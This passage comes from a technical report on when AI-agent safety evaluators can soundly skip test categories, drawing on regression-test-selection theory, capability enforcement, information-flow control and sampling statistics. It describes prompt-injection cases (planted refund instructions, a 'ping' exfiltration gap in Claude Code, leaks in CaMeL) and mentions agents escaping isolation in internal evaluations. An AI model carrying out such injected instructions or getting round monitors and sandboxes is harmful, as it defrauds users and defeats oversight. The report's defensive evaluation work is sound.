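time saved = time for all tests − time for selected tests − time for analysis.

In early trials, analysing one large system took longer than running its whole test suite. The researchers therefore designed a method that first finds the parts of a program that a change might affect, then analyses only those parts in detail. On three Java systems of between 70,000 and more than 500,000 lines, it cut testing time by an average of 19%, 36% and 63%.

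Rothermel and Harrold also found that savings varied widely. They tried their method on seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines, using 132 faulty versions. On average it selected 55.6% of the tests, but for one scheduling program it selected 93.6% and saved only 28 seconds. On a 49,316-line program that was part of an internet game, it selected 4.8% of the tests on average and cut the time needed by 82% to 93%. That program handles one player command at a time, which probably explains why most tests never reached the changed code. The researchers wrote the game's 1,035 tests themselves and estimated part of the analysis time because their tools couldn't process 15% of the procedures.

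### Missed failures in continuous integration

Many developers use continuous integration, in which a server rebuilds and tests a program each time someone submits a change. Shi and colleagues replayed these runs for 22 Java projects using three selection tools and compared the results with full runs.

The first tool, GIB, looks for changes in modules, the large parts that developers divide a program into. It runs every test in a changed module and in any module that depends on it. *Comparing Module- and Class-Level Regression Test Selection in Continuous Integration* (Zhao, 2018) gives an example with five tests across three modules, where one change makes GIB run four of the tests. The second tool, Ekstazi, tracks smaller units called classes, so it can usually skip more tests. The third tool combines the two methods.

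In runs where every test passed, Ekstazi selected 30.6% of the tests on average, but the whole process still took 76% as long as a full run. Each run starts on a fresh machine that has to compile the program, and selecting fewer tests doesn't shorten that step.

Shi and colleagues found that the tools missed 39 failures that appeared in full runs. Of these, 38 came from flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. The researchers also replayed 19 failed runs from pull requests, which are proposed changes to the main program, after confirming that the failures were not flaky. Ekstazi missed none of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and Ekstazi couldn't run on another 18 failed pull requests.

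The researchers see a benefit in the tools skipping flaky failures, because developers would otherwise waste time looking for a fault in their latest change. Safety evaluators have less reason to want this, since an agent that pays a fraudulent refund in one run out of 20 has a serious fault.

The combined tool missed a real failure when the team ran it alongside current builds for 20 days. The team had configured it to ignore several types of file that seldom affect tests, including text files. But one project, LanguageTool, uses text files in its tests, and the tool skipped a test that failed after one of them changed. The list of ignored files worked much like an applicability rule for pruning, because it treated certain files as irrelevant in advance, which was wrong for this project.

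Ekstazi would have missed that failure too, because it tracks only code. To estimate how often this could happen, the researchers recorded which other files the tests opened. An average of 7.5% of changes affected these files in every project but one, where no change did. A method can therefore be safe for every change to the code and still miss the effects of changes to settings or data.

### Code that is hard to analyse

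A change to a program can alter what unedited code does. In an example from Orso and colleagues, a Java program calls a method named foo on an object. The object's class has no foo of its own, so the call runs the parent class's version. When a programmer adds a foo to the object's class, the same call runs the new version instead. A tool that selected only tests running edited lines could miss this change in behavior, so their technique also examines code that refers to the changed class or to classes related to it by inheritance.

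Reflection, which lets a program inspect its own classes and methods while it runs and use them without an ordinary call, is harder to handle. A program might, for instance, act differently depending on how many fields a class has. Adding an unused field would then change what the program does. A program can also work out the name of a class only at run time and then load it, so an analyst reading the code may not know which class the program will load.

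Orso and colleagues handle some of these cases by analysis. For others, they assume that the user will supply the information needed, such as which classes the program could load at a given point. Their tool warns the user if this information is missing, but it can't warn them if the information is wrong, so in these cases the supposedly proven result depends on the user's declaration being correct.

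Python programs are especially difficult to trace because a variable can hold different types of object at different times, so it is often unclear which function a line will call. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites a comparison on 50 projects in which a leading tool for tracing calls from the code alone failed on 11. On the other 39, it found only 49% of the calls that a second tool recorded while the programs ran.

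Tracking whole files is safer, but it saves little time in Python because importing one file often loads many others. In the ten projects that Wang and colleagues studied, a test file loaded 83% of the source files on average, so a change to one source file could affect most tests.

Their own tool, NameRTS, traces dependencies by name. If a test uses the name "get_value", the tool at first treats everything in the loaded files with that name as reachable from the test. It then follows the names used in that code in turn. This can make a test appear to depend on much of the program, so the tool rules out some links using the context of a name and records of earlier runs. It selects a test file if the file can still reach a changed piece of code.

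Wang and colleagues compared NameRTS on 500 changes with two tools that track files. EkstaP is a cautious tool they built for the comparison, and BabelRTS is an existing tool. They counted a tool as safe on a change if it selected every test file they had found to depend on the changed code.

| Tool | Test files skipped | Testing time saved | Changes on which it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EkstaP | 7.42% | 3.10% | 100% |
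| BabelRTS | 28.36% | 21.95% | 76.6% |
| NameRTS | 69.90% | 45.59% | 99.6% |

Skipping a large share of the tests can be a sign that something has gone wrong. On the matplotlib project, BabelRTS skipped 97.63% of the test files but was safe on only 14% of the changes. It treated the project's main folder as the location of the source code, which was actually in a subfolder, so it missed most of the links between the tests and the code.

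The 99.6% for NameRTS is a measurement, and unlike Rothermel and Harrold's theorem, it doesn't guarantee anything about the next change. NameRTS missed affected tests on two of the 500 changes. In one case, an earlier test had left information in a shared cache, so a later test skipped a function it would normally have called. The record of that run made the function look irrelevant. In the other, an outside library called a function in the project, and NameRTS doesn't analyse outside libraries.

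NameRTS also doesn't track code that a program assembles as text and then runs, for example with Python's "eval" function. Wang and colleagues saw no misses from this in their 500 changes, but this gap could matter more for an AI agent that runs code it has just written.

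## Conditions under which skipping a category loses nothing

Rothermel and Harrold's theorem is about two versions of a program, so it doesn't apply directly to an evaluator who has one agent and a list of features. But a similar proof is possible with features in place of code. The derivation below is original to this report.

### Three conditions and a proof

Let D be the features that the developer declares, A the features that the agent can reach, and R the features that a test category is said to require. The applicability rule skips the category if D lacks any feature in R. Skipping the category loses nothing if three conditions hold:

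1. Necessity: no test in the category can fail unless the agent can reach every feature in R.
2. Completeness: A ⊆ D, meaning that the declared profile lists every feature the agent can reach.
3. Stability: A is the same in deployment as it was at assessment.

A test "can fail" if its scoring rule gives the agent any chance of failing, however small.

The proof works by contraposition. It shows that if the deployed agent can fail a test, the rule would have run that test's category:

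- Suppose the deployed agent can fail a test in the category.
- By necessity, it can reach every feature in R.
- By stability, it could also reach those features at assessment.
- By completeness, the profile lists them, so R ⊆ A ⊆ D.
- The profile therefore lacks nothing in R, and the rule runs the category.

So if the rule skips a category, the deployed agent cannot fail any test in it.

The conditions are sufficient, but skipping a single category may require less. To skip the code-execution category, the evaluator only has to know that the agent can't execute code. If the retailer forgot to declare a calendar tool, the profile would be incomplete, but the agent still couldn't run a script. Completeness matters when the evaluator uses one profile to decide on every category at once.

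Losing a feature after assessment also causes no problem, unless a category applies only to agents that lack the feature. An example is the test in which an agent without persistent memory is asked what it promised last week. For such tests, D, A and R have to include "no persistent memory" as if it were a feature.

### A counterexample for each condition

In each of these cases, only one of the three conditions is unmet, and the retailer's agent can still fail a test that the evaluator skipped.

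Necessity fails if some tests in a category don't need the required feature. Suppose the category on attacks through web pages requires a browser. In one of its tests, a customer pastes the text of a page into the chat, and the text includes an instruction to refund somebody else's order. The agent has no browser, as declared, but it can read the message and pay the refund.

Completeness fails if a declared tool does more than its name suggests. Suppose an order-lookup tool accepts any database command the agent writes. The developer declares "order lookup" and "no code execution", but the agent can write a command that deletes the order records, and the code-execution tests check for such deletions.

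Stability fails if a tool changes after the assessment. Suppose the refund tool takes only an order number and an amount. The payment company later adds an optional field that makes the tool fetch a receipt from a web address. The agent can now read web pages, including hostile ones. *SchemaCaps* (2026) concerns updates of this kind, which developers have little reason to notice because existing calls still work. A company might widen a field carelessly while adding a function, or maliciously to gain control of the agent.

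### Pruning as a claim that tests are obsolete

Rothermel and Harrold's theorem applies only after testers have removed the obsolete tests, and it includes no method for identifying them. Rothermel and Harrold consider this assumption unavoidable because testers who can't tell whether a test is obsolete can't judge whether its result is correct.

An evaluator who skips a category makes a similar claim, that its tests have no bearing on this system. The voice recordings fit the 1997 definition of an obsolete test fairly well, since a recording isn't a valid input for a text-only agent. The code-execution tests don't fit it, because a typed message is still a valid input and the retailer still requires the order records to survive. An evaluator who skips those tests does so because they expect the agent to pass them.

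Regression test selection and pruning differ most clearly when a developer removes a feature. Suppose the retailer's first agent had persistent memory and its second has none. Both versions' specifications still forbid customers to rewrite the refund policy. Das and Gary define the candidates for regression testing as the tests of specifications that both versions share, which would include the memory-poisoning tests. Rothermel and Harrold's algorithm would then select any of those tests that used to run the deleted memory code. Pruning drops the memory-poisoning tests because the agent no longer has persistent memory.

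An evaluator can't cite safe selection to justify pruning, because wrongly judging tests obsolete can remove a fault-revealing one before the selection algorithm starts.

### Why the method for code transfers badly to models

Selecting tests by the code they run saves time when most tests never reach the changed code. This is unlikely with a language model, because its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and every test uses the same weights. If the weights change, a safe rule would select the whole suite, just as the algorithm selected all three tests when a check was added at the start of the avg procedure.

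*ReCatcher* (2025), a regression-testing tool for models that write Python, gives some evidence that the effects of such changes spread. When developers merged a coding model with a general-purpose one, several aspects of code quality got worse, including logical correctness, which fell by up to 18%. These tests covered programming, so they don't show how far a similar change would affect safety.

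The effects of changing an agent's instructions are also hard to contain. *GIF* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how information flows through a language model, notes that any token (a word or part of a word) may weakly affect any later one. An analysis that looks for no influence at all is therefore either far too cautious or too hard to compute. If the retailer adds a sentence about gift cards to its agent's instructions, an evaluator can't assume that the agent will still answer questions about refunds the same way.

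*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running an entire regression suite whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the method of ranking retrieved documents changes. The suite is a small set of important cases and past failures, which limits the effort of running it.

The software around the model is easier to divide into parts that can be tested separately. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a method that records an agent's calls to its model and tools, then replays some of them while running new code for the rest. Suppose the retailer's agent once asked for a £500 refund on a £50 order, and the developer then adds a limit to the refund tool. A replay can send the same request to the new tool and check that the tool rejects it. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, full replays made no model calls and reproduced each run identically 20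 times. The developer learns whether the new code works, but not how the model would respond to the rejection, because the recording doesn't contain one.

Even for changes to this software, one recorded run is a poor basis for skipping a test. Suppose the agent calls the refund tool in one of a test's 20 runs. If the developer recorded one of the other 19 runs, the test would seem unrelated to the tool.

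Some developers ask a language model which tests to run. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of agents that repair software, calls this "unsound in both directions". The model may pick irrelevant tests, which can lead the agent to reject a correct repair, or it may omit relevant tests and miss a new fault. *CASPER* (2026), which covers systems built on language models, only ranks groups of tests by how likely a change is to have affected them. The ranking helps a tester with a limited budget, but it doesn't prove that the lowest-ranked groups are safe to skip.

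### Declared and enforced absence

A developer can enforce "no code execution" by installing something that stops the agent from running code, whatever the model outputs. This gives an evaluator much better grounds for accepting completeness than a declaration, which only describes the agent.

Forbidden actions are easy to confuse with unreachable ones because "the agent can't do that" has several meanings. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates what an agent can technically do from its assigned role and from the authority its owner grants it. For example, a research agent might be able to write a valid order to a stockbroker even though its authority forbids placing one. In the proof, a forbidden action counts as unreachable only if something blocks it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives a suitable criterion: an agent has no authority to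 affect a resource if no request that passes through the checking layer can succeed without a new grant.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program. A reference monitor, which is software outside the model, checks each action against a policy before it happens, so the resulting guarantee doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

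Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built such a system for coding agents, called CapScope. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent opens any project file, a separate model call reads the user's request and the file names, and proposes the permissions the task needs.
2. Ordinary code checks the proposal and turns it into a fixed list, stored where the agent's model can't edit it.
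3. When the agent delegates work, each helper agent receives only permissions from within that list.
4. The system checks every tool call and carries it out only if the caller holds a permission that covers it.

Every action the agent takes through its tools therefore falls under some permission. If the declared profile lists everything those permissions allow, then A ⊆ D. The retailer could grant permission only to look up orders and to pay refunds up to the value of an order. If the model then issued a command to run a script, the system would refuse it. The evaluator could confirm this by examining the code that checks permissions, which, unlike the model, is ordinary software that testers can analyse.

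Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three alternatives on a repair task with hostile instructions planted in files or tool output, using 75 runs for each. The agent carried out the planted action in three runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 with each alternative. It completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with the alternatives, so the restrictions had little effect on how many repairs it completed.

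### Limits on the flow of information

A permission controls whether an agent may use a tool or a file, but not what the agent does with the data it gets. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload its work. An agent with permission to read the key could also send it somewhere else. Information-flow control addresses this by tracking where data came from and where it may go.

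Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system called FIDES that gives each piece of data two labels, one for how far to trust it and one for who may see it. When the model reads something, the conversation takes on the stricter of the old and new labels:

new label = old label ⊔ label of the data,

where ⊔ means the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Before an important action, FIDES checks the labels against a policy.

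Suppose a courier's note on an order contains a hidden instruction to refund another customer. If the retailer's agent reads the note, FIDES treats the conversation as untrusted and blocks the refund. To let the agent keep working, FIDES can instead hide the note from the main model and ask a second model, which has no tools, to extract only the delivery date.

The retailer's agent would still have its refund tool, but the courier's note could no longer trigger it. If information-flow control prevents outside text from triggering refunds, an evaluator could treat that capability as a missing feature and skip the tests that depend on it. This is an inference from how the system works, and neither Costa and colleagues nor the other researchers propose skipping tests on this basis.

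The approach is particularly hard to apply to customer service because Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, and the retailer's customers may be the attackers. The policy would not stop a dishonest customer if the retailer marked customers' messages as trusted, but marking them as untrusted would block every refund they asked for unless a person approved it.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents that use a web browser. The system blocks all of the browser's code-execution tools, because nobody can determine in advance what arbitrary code will do. In their tests, the researchers assumed that the attacker chooses the model's output whenever untrusted text reaches it. The system stopped all 56 attacks with each of five models, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, a defence that checks only data moving between websites.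 The agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks. This kind of test suits a claim of enforced absence, because the result doesn't depend on whether a particular model resists the attack.

### What enforcement leaves unproved

An enforced limit works only if the checking layer sees every action and the policy correctly describes what each permitted action can do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once had a flaw in its policy. It asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it allowed "ping", which checks whether another computer responds, without approval. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an attacker could hide instructions in a code file that made the agent read a secret key and send it out as part of the address to ping.

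CapScope has a similar gap, because permission to run pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, also lets the agent run any code in the project's files. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend isolating the whole process as well. Isolation can also fail, as it did when agents in internal evaluations escaped through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

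Information-flow control can miss data that leave the part of the system it tracks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two such leaks in CaMeL, an earlier defence. In one, a program skips an assignment because a customer's bank balance is high. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when an assignment runs, so the variable stays public, and an email that depends on it reveals the balance. In the other, an attacker learns one bit of a secret each time the system blocks an attempt and tries again.

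Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents that closes these gaps. They prove that secret data can't change the probabilities of what an outside observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the result. The theorem covers only data labelled as secret, so it can't protect a customer's address that somebody labelled as public. *SPA* (2026) raises a related concern that the guarantees of systems with more detailed policies depend on somebody writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

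Enforcement also provides little evidence about whether an agent will use its permitted features safely. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) calls permission checks "a genuine guarantee at the boundary" they govern, but notes that a permitted call can rest on outdated evidence. The retailer's agent might pay a permitted refund based on an order record that was correct yesterday, even though another employee has since refunded the same order. The evaluator still has to run the tests on misuse of business tools.

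Blocking a feature doesn't show that a failure requires that feature. For example, a perfect block on web browsing does nothing about hostile text that a customer pastes into the chat. Whether a block makes it safe to skip a test also depends on how failures are scored. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* doesn't count a prohibited action as a violation if the monitor blocks it in time, but under LPS-Bench's scoring the attempt alone can be a failure.

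Stability requires the limits themselves to stay the same. CapScope can ask a user to approve an extra permission during a task, although Bouras and colleagues switched this off for their experiment. If the retailer's staff could approve new permissions, the deployed agent might gain features that the assessed one lacked. *SchemaCaps* offers some protection against tool changes by comparing each call with the original grant. By default, it assumes that any field the developer hasn't classified could give the agent more power.

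### Random behaviour

An evaluator who can't prove the three conditions might instead run a few tests from a category and skip the rest if the agent passes. But one pass proves little, because agents vary from run to run. If q is the chance of failure on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

An agent that fails one run in 20 has a 95% chance of passing a single run and a 36% chance of passing 20 in a row. The chance of passing every run falls below 5% at 59 runs.

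An evaluator learns more from a failure than from a pass, because one confirmed failure in a skipped category shows that at least one of the three conditions is false. *CASPER* notes that a single failure is less informative in a system built on a language model than in ordinary software, since it may be a chance error rather than a lasting defect, but even a chance error shows that the agent can fail.

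Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a statistical definition of a test for agents. Each test has an input, the properties expected of the output, and an evaluator that marks each run as acceptable or not. The tester also chooses three numbers (α, β, n), where α and β are the error rates the tester will tolerate and n is the number of runs, and a required pass rate θ between 0 and 1. From the results, AgentAssay calculates a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true pass rate with probability 1 − α. It then gives one of three verdicts:

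- Pass, if the whole interval is at or above θ.
- Fail, if the whole interval is below θ.
- Inconclusive, if the interval includes θ but also extends below it.

Suppose θ is 85%, α is 5%, and the agent passes 90% of its runs. The verdict is inconclusive with 50 or 100 runs, but with 200 the interval is narrow enough for a pass.

Bhardwaj proves that if the true pass rate is below θ, the chance of a "pass" verdict is at most α. (The definitions assign this error to β, but the theorem bounds it by α.) The guarantee covers one test at a time, with the number of runs fixed in advance. It assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success, which may be false if the model's provider reuses stored answers or updates the model partway through. The proof uses an exact confidence interval, while the software uses an approximate one called the Wilson interval. The pass rate counts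 outputs that the evaluator accepts, so a dangerous agent can pass if the evaluator overlooks unsafe answers.

Because θ has to be below 1, the method can never show that an agent cannot fail. It can show that failure is rare, at a cost that rises steeply. With α at 5% and the exact interval, an agent that never fails would need this many runs to earn a pass:

| Required pass rate | Runs for one test | Runs for a category of 100 tests |
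|---|---|---|
| 95% | 72 | 7,200 |
| 99% | 368 | 36,800 |
| 99.9% | 3,688 | 368,800 |

Even then, each test carries up to a 5% risk of a false pass. If the agent fell just short of the required rate on all 100 tests, it could pass up to five of them by chance, on average.

Bhardwaj also adapts a method that stops testing once the evidence is strong enough. In experiments with three kinds of task, it needed about 22 runs per check, compared with 100 for a fixed-size test. But the agents' pass rate stayed at 100%, so there was no drop in performance to detect. Bhardwaj has not yet reported the experiments with deliberately introduced faults, and did not test agents under attack. A pass rate for one fixed message would also be weak evidence of how an agent handles an attacker who keeps rewording it.

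Bhardwaj points out that a violation in a genuine recording of an agent's past work proves, without any new runs, that the agent can commit it. The retailer could search its existing chat logs for signs of failures in the four categories that the evaluator skipped. Finding one would invalidate the decision to skip that category, but finding none would not prove that the three conditions hold.

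## The case for running every category, in full or in samples

Evaluators who trust neither a declaration nor a proof that a system lacks a feature can keep every category of test. A full run uses every test, so nobody has to judge which are relevant. A sampled run uses some tests from each category, which takes less work but leaves evaluators unsure how the system would do on the rest.

### Why run tests that look irrelevant

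Of the three conditions for a sound skip, necessity is the hardest to check, because someone has to think of every way an agent without the feature could fail the test. For example, an evaluator who hadn't thought of customers pasting hostile web pages into the chat would have skipped a test that the retailer's agent could fail. Running the whole suite can reveal such failures even if nobody predicted them.

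Tests also cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running a coding agent on 500 tasks at about $225, or 45 cents a task. At that price, the 400 tests that the retailer's evaluator skipped would cost $180, less than the retailer could lose on one fraudulent refund.

### When choosing tests costs more than running them

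Choosing tests costs money too. In 1991 two software researchers, Leung and White, published a condition for when it pays. Rosenblum and Weyuker (1996), in *Predicting the Cost-Effectiveness of Regression Testing Strategies*, write it as

s × |S| < r × (|T| − |S|),

where |T| is the number of tests in the suite, |S| is the number selected, s is the cost of analysis per selected test, and r is the cost of running one test and checking its result. In other words, choosing the tests has to cost less than running the ones left out.

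For the retailer, |T| is 1,000 and |S| is 600, so choosing the tests has to cost less than $180, or 30 cents for each selected test. Pruning easily meets this condition if the evaluator only compares a declared profile with a table of required features, which takes minutes. But checking that the skips are sound takes longer, and it would be cheaper to run the skipped tests. If an engineer costs $90 an hour, $180 pays for two hours, which leaves 18 seconds to read each of the 400 skipped tests and decide whether the agent could fail it without the feature.

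The answer changes if the evaluator can reuse the analysis. Running the skipped tests four times a year, with five attempts at each, would cost $3,600 a year, enough to pay for 40 hours of checking. The evaluator would have to repeat some of the checking whenever the agent or the suite changed.

Rosenblum and Weyuker describe a case in which selecting tests took longer than running them all. Engineers applied a safe test selection tool to 31 versions of KornShell, a program that interprets typed commands. For 24 of the 30 versions after the first, the tool selected every test. For the other six, the analysis took more time than it saved. Recording which code a test used took 0.765 minutes of processor time, while running the test took 0.052. Even the shortest command passes through all the main parts of KornShell, so a change to any of them affects most tests. Agents have a similar problem,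 since every test uses the same model weights.

Leung and White's condition has no term for the harm that an omitted test might have prevented. For safety testing, an evaluator could add one:

cost of analysis + (chance of a missed harm × cost of that harm) < cost of the omitted tests.

Suppose the analysis is free and a missed failure would cost the retailer $50,000. Skipping the 400 tests then saves money on average only if the chance of missing such a failure is below 0.36%. Few evaluators could justify an estimate that low from a declaration alone.

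This argument would also justify almost any other cheap test, including many that nobody has written yet, so the evaluator still has to weigh the skipped tests against other uses of the money. Money may also be the wrong measure. Rosenblum and Weyuker point out that some projects get only a few hours a week in a shared test laboratory, so an analysis that saves laboratory time can be worthwhile even if it does not meet the condition. Expert attackers' time may be just as scarce for AI evaluators.

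### Tests that need a missing tool

Evaluators can't run some tests as written because the agent lacks the microphone or browser they need. If the attack depends only on the words, they can type out the recording or paste in the web page's text instead. This doesn't work for a voice attack that relies on imitating a customer's voice, or for a web attack that needs the agent to click a button.

The evaluator could also connect an imitation tool, like those in AgentHarm. This would test a different system from the one in use, so the evaluator should report the result separately. The result could still be useful if the retailer is considering adding a browser, or if an update might add one by accident.

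Suppose the evaluator can deliver all the code-execution and memory tests, 90 of the voice tests and 40 of the web tests. The full run would then include 930 tests, scored by category so that trivial passes don't dilute the failure rate. The report would list the other 70 as undelivered.

### Failures that the suite doesn't cover

A full run can find only the failures that its tests look for. Chen and colleagues, whose new test cases exposed gaps in three agent-safety benchmarks, produced those cases with a tool called SafeAudit. The audit has four steps:

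1. A language model reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might set off. For each sequence, it looks for ways the agent could go wrong when it looks something up, acts on it or checks the result.
2. The model turns these patterns into test cases, varying the user's job, the situation and how much the user leaves to the agent.
3. For each case in the existing benchmark, a model writes a rule that would prevent the unsafe behaviour. The researchers reduce these to a small set that covers as many of the benchmark's cases as possible.
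4. They add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and rerun the new cases, dropping each case once the agent handles it safely. Any case that is still unsafe after the last rule counts as uncovered.

The researchers took four environments, such as email or travel, from each benchmark and generated 500 cases for each environment. With three inexpensive models, the uncovered share ranged from 5.6% to 78.0%. They also tested five stronger models in five environments, and GPT-5 did best, with 6.6% to 13.4% uncovered.

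In one uncovered case, a user wanted the agent to reply to an invoice using the payment link from the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different, possibly malicious one. A refund agent that handles several messages about an order could make a similar mistake.

These percentages don't directly measure how many dangers a benchmark omits, because an agent may break a rule that covers the case, and weaker models probably do this more often. The model that judged safety was also wrong about 8.5% of the time in an earlier check, so small differences between results mean little. SafeAudit also didn't find everything. An existing method called SIRAJ, which starts from a list of risk categories, had a higher uncovered share in five of 36 comparisons.

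Still, even GPT-5 behaved unsafely in cases that the benchmark's rules didn't prevent. This weakens the argument for spending the whole budget on an existing suite. The retailer's evaluator might learn more from 400 new cases about refunds than from 400 old tests that mostly concern missing features. But new cases also bring diminishing returns. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of cases in two environments, the uncovered share rose at first and then levelled off.

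### How well a sample estimates the full result

An evaluator sampling the retailer's suite might run 20 tests from each of the ten categories. That makes 200 tests, a third of the number in the pruned run, and leaves no category untested.

Asgari and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, compared 14 ways of choosing a sample of tasks for testing AI agents. They used ten benchmarks, which had between 45 and 607 tasks each. One method chose tasks at random, seven came from conventional software testing, and six picked tasks that looked difficult. None required running the agent first. Using published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark, the researchers compared each agent's results on samples of 10%, 20% and 50% of the tasks with its full result.

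One of the seven software-testing methods, Category Partition, is close to the idea of a sampled run. It groups tasks by features such as subject, length and whether they contain an error message. It then goes round the groups, taking one task from each until it has enough. With 20% samples, it had the lowest median error of any method on five benchmarks, but it was worse than random choice on three:

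| Benchmark | Error with random choice (percentage points) | Error with Category Partition (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench Mini | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| USACO | 4.2 | 13.8 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| GAIA | 5.9 | 4.7 |
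| Online-Mind2Web | 4.8 | 1.7 |

TAU-bench Airline, in which agents use tools while talking to customers, is the benchmark most like the retailer's agent. Neither method did well on it, probably because a 20% sample contained only ten tasks.

Category Partition can skew the overall failure rate because it samples small categories as heavily as large ones. In SWE-bench Verified, 30 of the 89 categories contain one task each, while the five largest contain 35.4% of all tasks. An evaluator can correct for this by weighting each category's failure rate by its share of the suite. The retailer's categories all have 100 tests, so equal samples need no correction.

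For one agent, GPT 5.2 Codex, Category Partition ran 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by only 0.8 percentage points. The median error across 13 agents was 1.8 points. Almost all the saving came from running fewer tasks, since a random sample of the same size cost about $45, but Category Partition gave a more accurate estimate.

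### Why finding failures is a different problem

The methods that estimated success rates well were poor at finding failures. The best method for finding failures on SWE-bench Verified used another language model to rate each task on five kinds of difficulty, then ran the hardest ones. In a 20% sample, it found a median of 53 failures, compared with 27.4 for random choice and 29 for Category Partition. But because it selected for hard tasks, its estimate of the success rate was off by 25.8 points.

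This method also missed most of the failures, finding 53 (about 39%) of the 136 tasks that GPT 5.2 Codex failed in the full benchmark.

The study gives no direct evidence about how well sampling finds safety failures, because all ten benchmarks measure capability and a "failure" is a task the agent didn't complete. The median agent failed between 27% and 77% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, but severe safety failures may be far rarer. The tasks that are hard to complete also aren't necessarily the ones that lead an agent to do harm.

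A sample can give an accurate pass rate and still miss a severe failure. Suppose the retailer's agent would pass 999 of its 1,000 tests but delete every order record in the other one. A random sample of 200 tests has an 80% chance of missing that test. If it does, the estimated pass rate is 100%, which is closer to the true rate of 99.9% than the 99.5% the evaluator would get if the sample included the failure.

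Spreading tests evenly across categories can also waste them. Suppose the agent would fail 60 of the 600 tests in the six relevant categories and six of the memory tests. A pruned run would find all 60 failures in the relevant categories but none of the six memory failures. Running 60 tests from each of the ten categories would also take 600 tests, but would find only about 40 failures on average, four of them in the memory category. A better plan might be to run the relevant categories in full and add a small sample from each category that the applicability rule would skip.

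### Predicting which tests will fail

Software developers also stretch a limited budget by predicting which tests will fail. In 2018 Facebook engineers described a system that learned from past test results which tests to run after each code change. It halved the infrastructure cost of testing changes and still detected more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is probably higher because a faulty change often fails several tests, and detecting one of those failures is enough to show that the change is faulty.

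A new agent has no past test results to guide the choice of tests. For conventional software, Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026) propose a substitute for those results in *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*. They train a model to learn which tests and pieces of code developers have tended to edit together, on the assumption that when code changes, the matching tests are worth running. They tried it on BMW's autonomous-driving software and two other large projects.

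Each method received a score from 0 to 1 for how early its ordering placed the failing tests. Random ordering scores about 0.5. The new method averaged 0.88, and a model trained on past failures scored between 0.93 and 0.98.

The new method did worse when the researchers added BMW's acceptance tests, which check that the software meets fixed requirements, including those for safety. Developers write most of these tests once and rarely change them, so the model has little to learn from. An outside evaluator's safety suite would probably have the same problem, because the agent's developers don't edit it alongside their code. Jungwirth and colleagues suggest running the selected tests during the week and the full suite at the weekend.

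### Auditing a skipped category

A small random sample can check whether an applicability rule was right to skip a category. Suppose the evaluator draws 30 tests at random from the category and the agent passes them all. If p is the agent's average failure rate in that category, the chance of 30 passes is about (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

If the true failure rate were higher than 9.5%, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 10%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

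Smaller samples prove much less. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), on when to let agents act without approval, calculates that after ten trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots, puts the upper limit at 13.9% after 20 such trials and 5.8% after 50.

For the retailer, an audit could work like this:

1. The evaluator converts the tests in the four skipped categories into a form the agent can receive, and lists any that can't be converted.
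2. From each category, the evaluator draws 30 of the converted tests at random. Choosing the easiest ones to deliver would bias the result.
3. If the agent fails any of the 30 and the evaluator confirms the failure, the whole category goes back into the suite.
4. If the agent passes all 30, the evaluator reports "0 failures in 30 tests, upper limit 9.5%" in place of "not applicable".

The audit adds 120 tests to the pruned run and costs about $54. If six of the 100 memory tests would expose a failure every time they were run, the audit has an 89% chance of running at least one of those six.

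The evaluator needs a separate sample for each category. If the agent passes 30 tests drawn from the full set of 400, the evaluator still can't rule out 36 failures in that set, and all of them might be in the memory category.

The report should also give the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% may not mean no failures if the number of trials or the rounding is missing. Human help can also distort the result. If the retailer's staff reject bad refunds during the audit, a clean result may show only that the staff are careful.

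### Why a clean sample is weak evidence about rare harms

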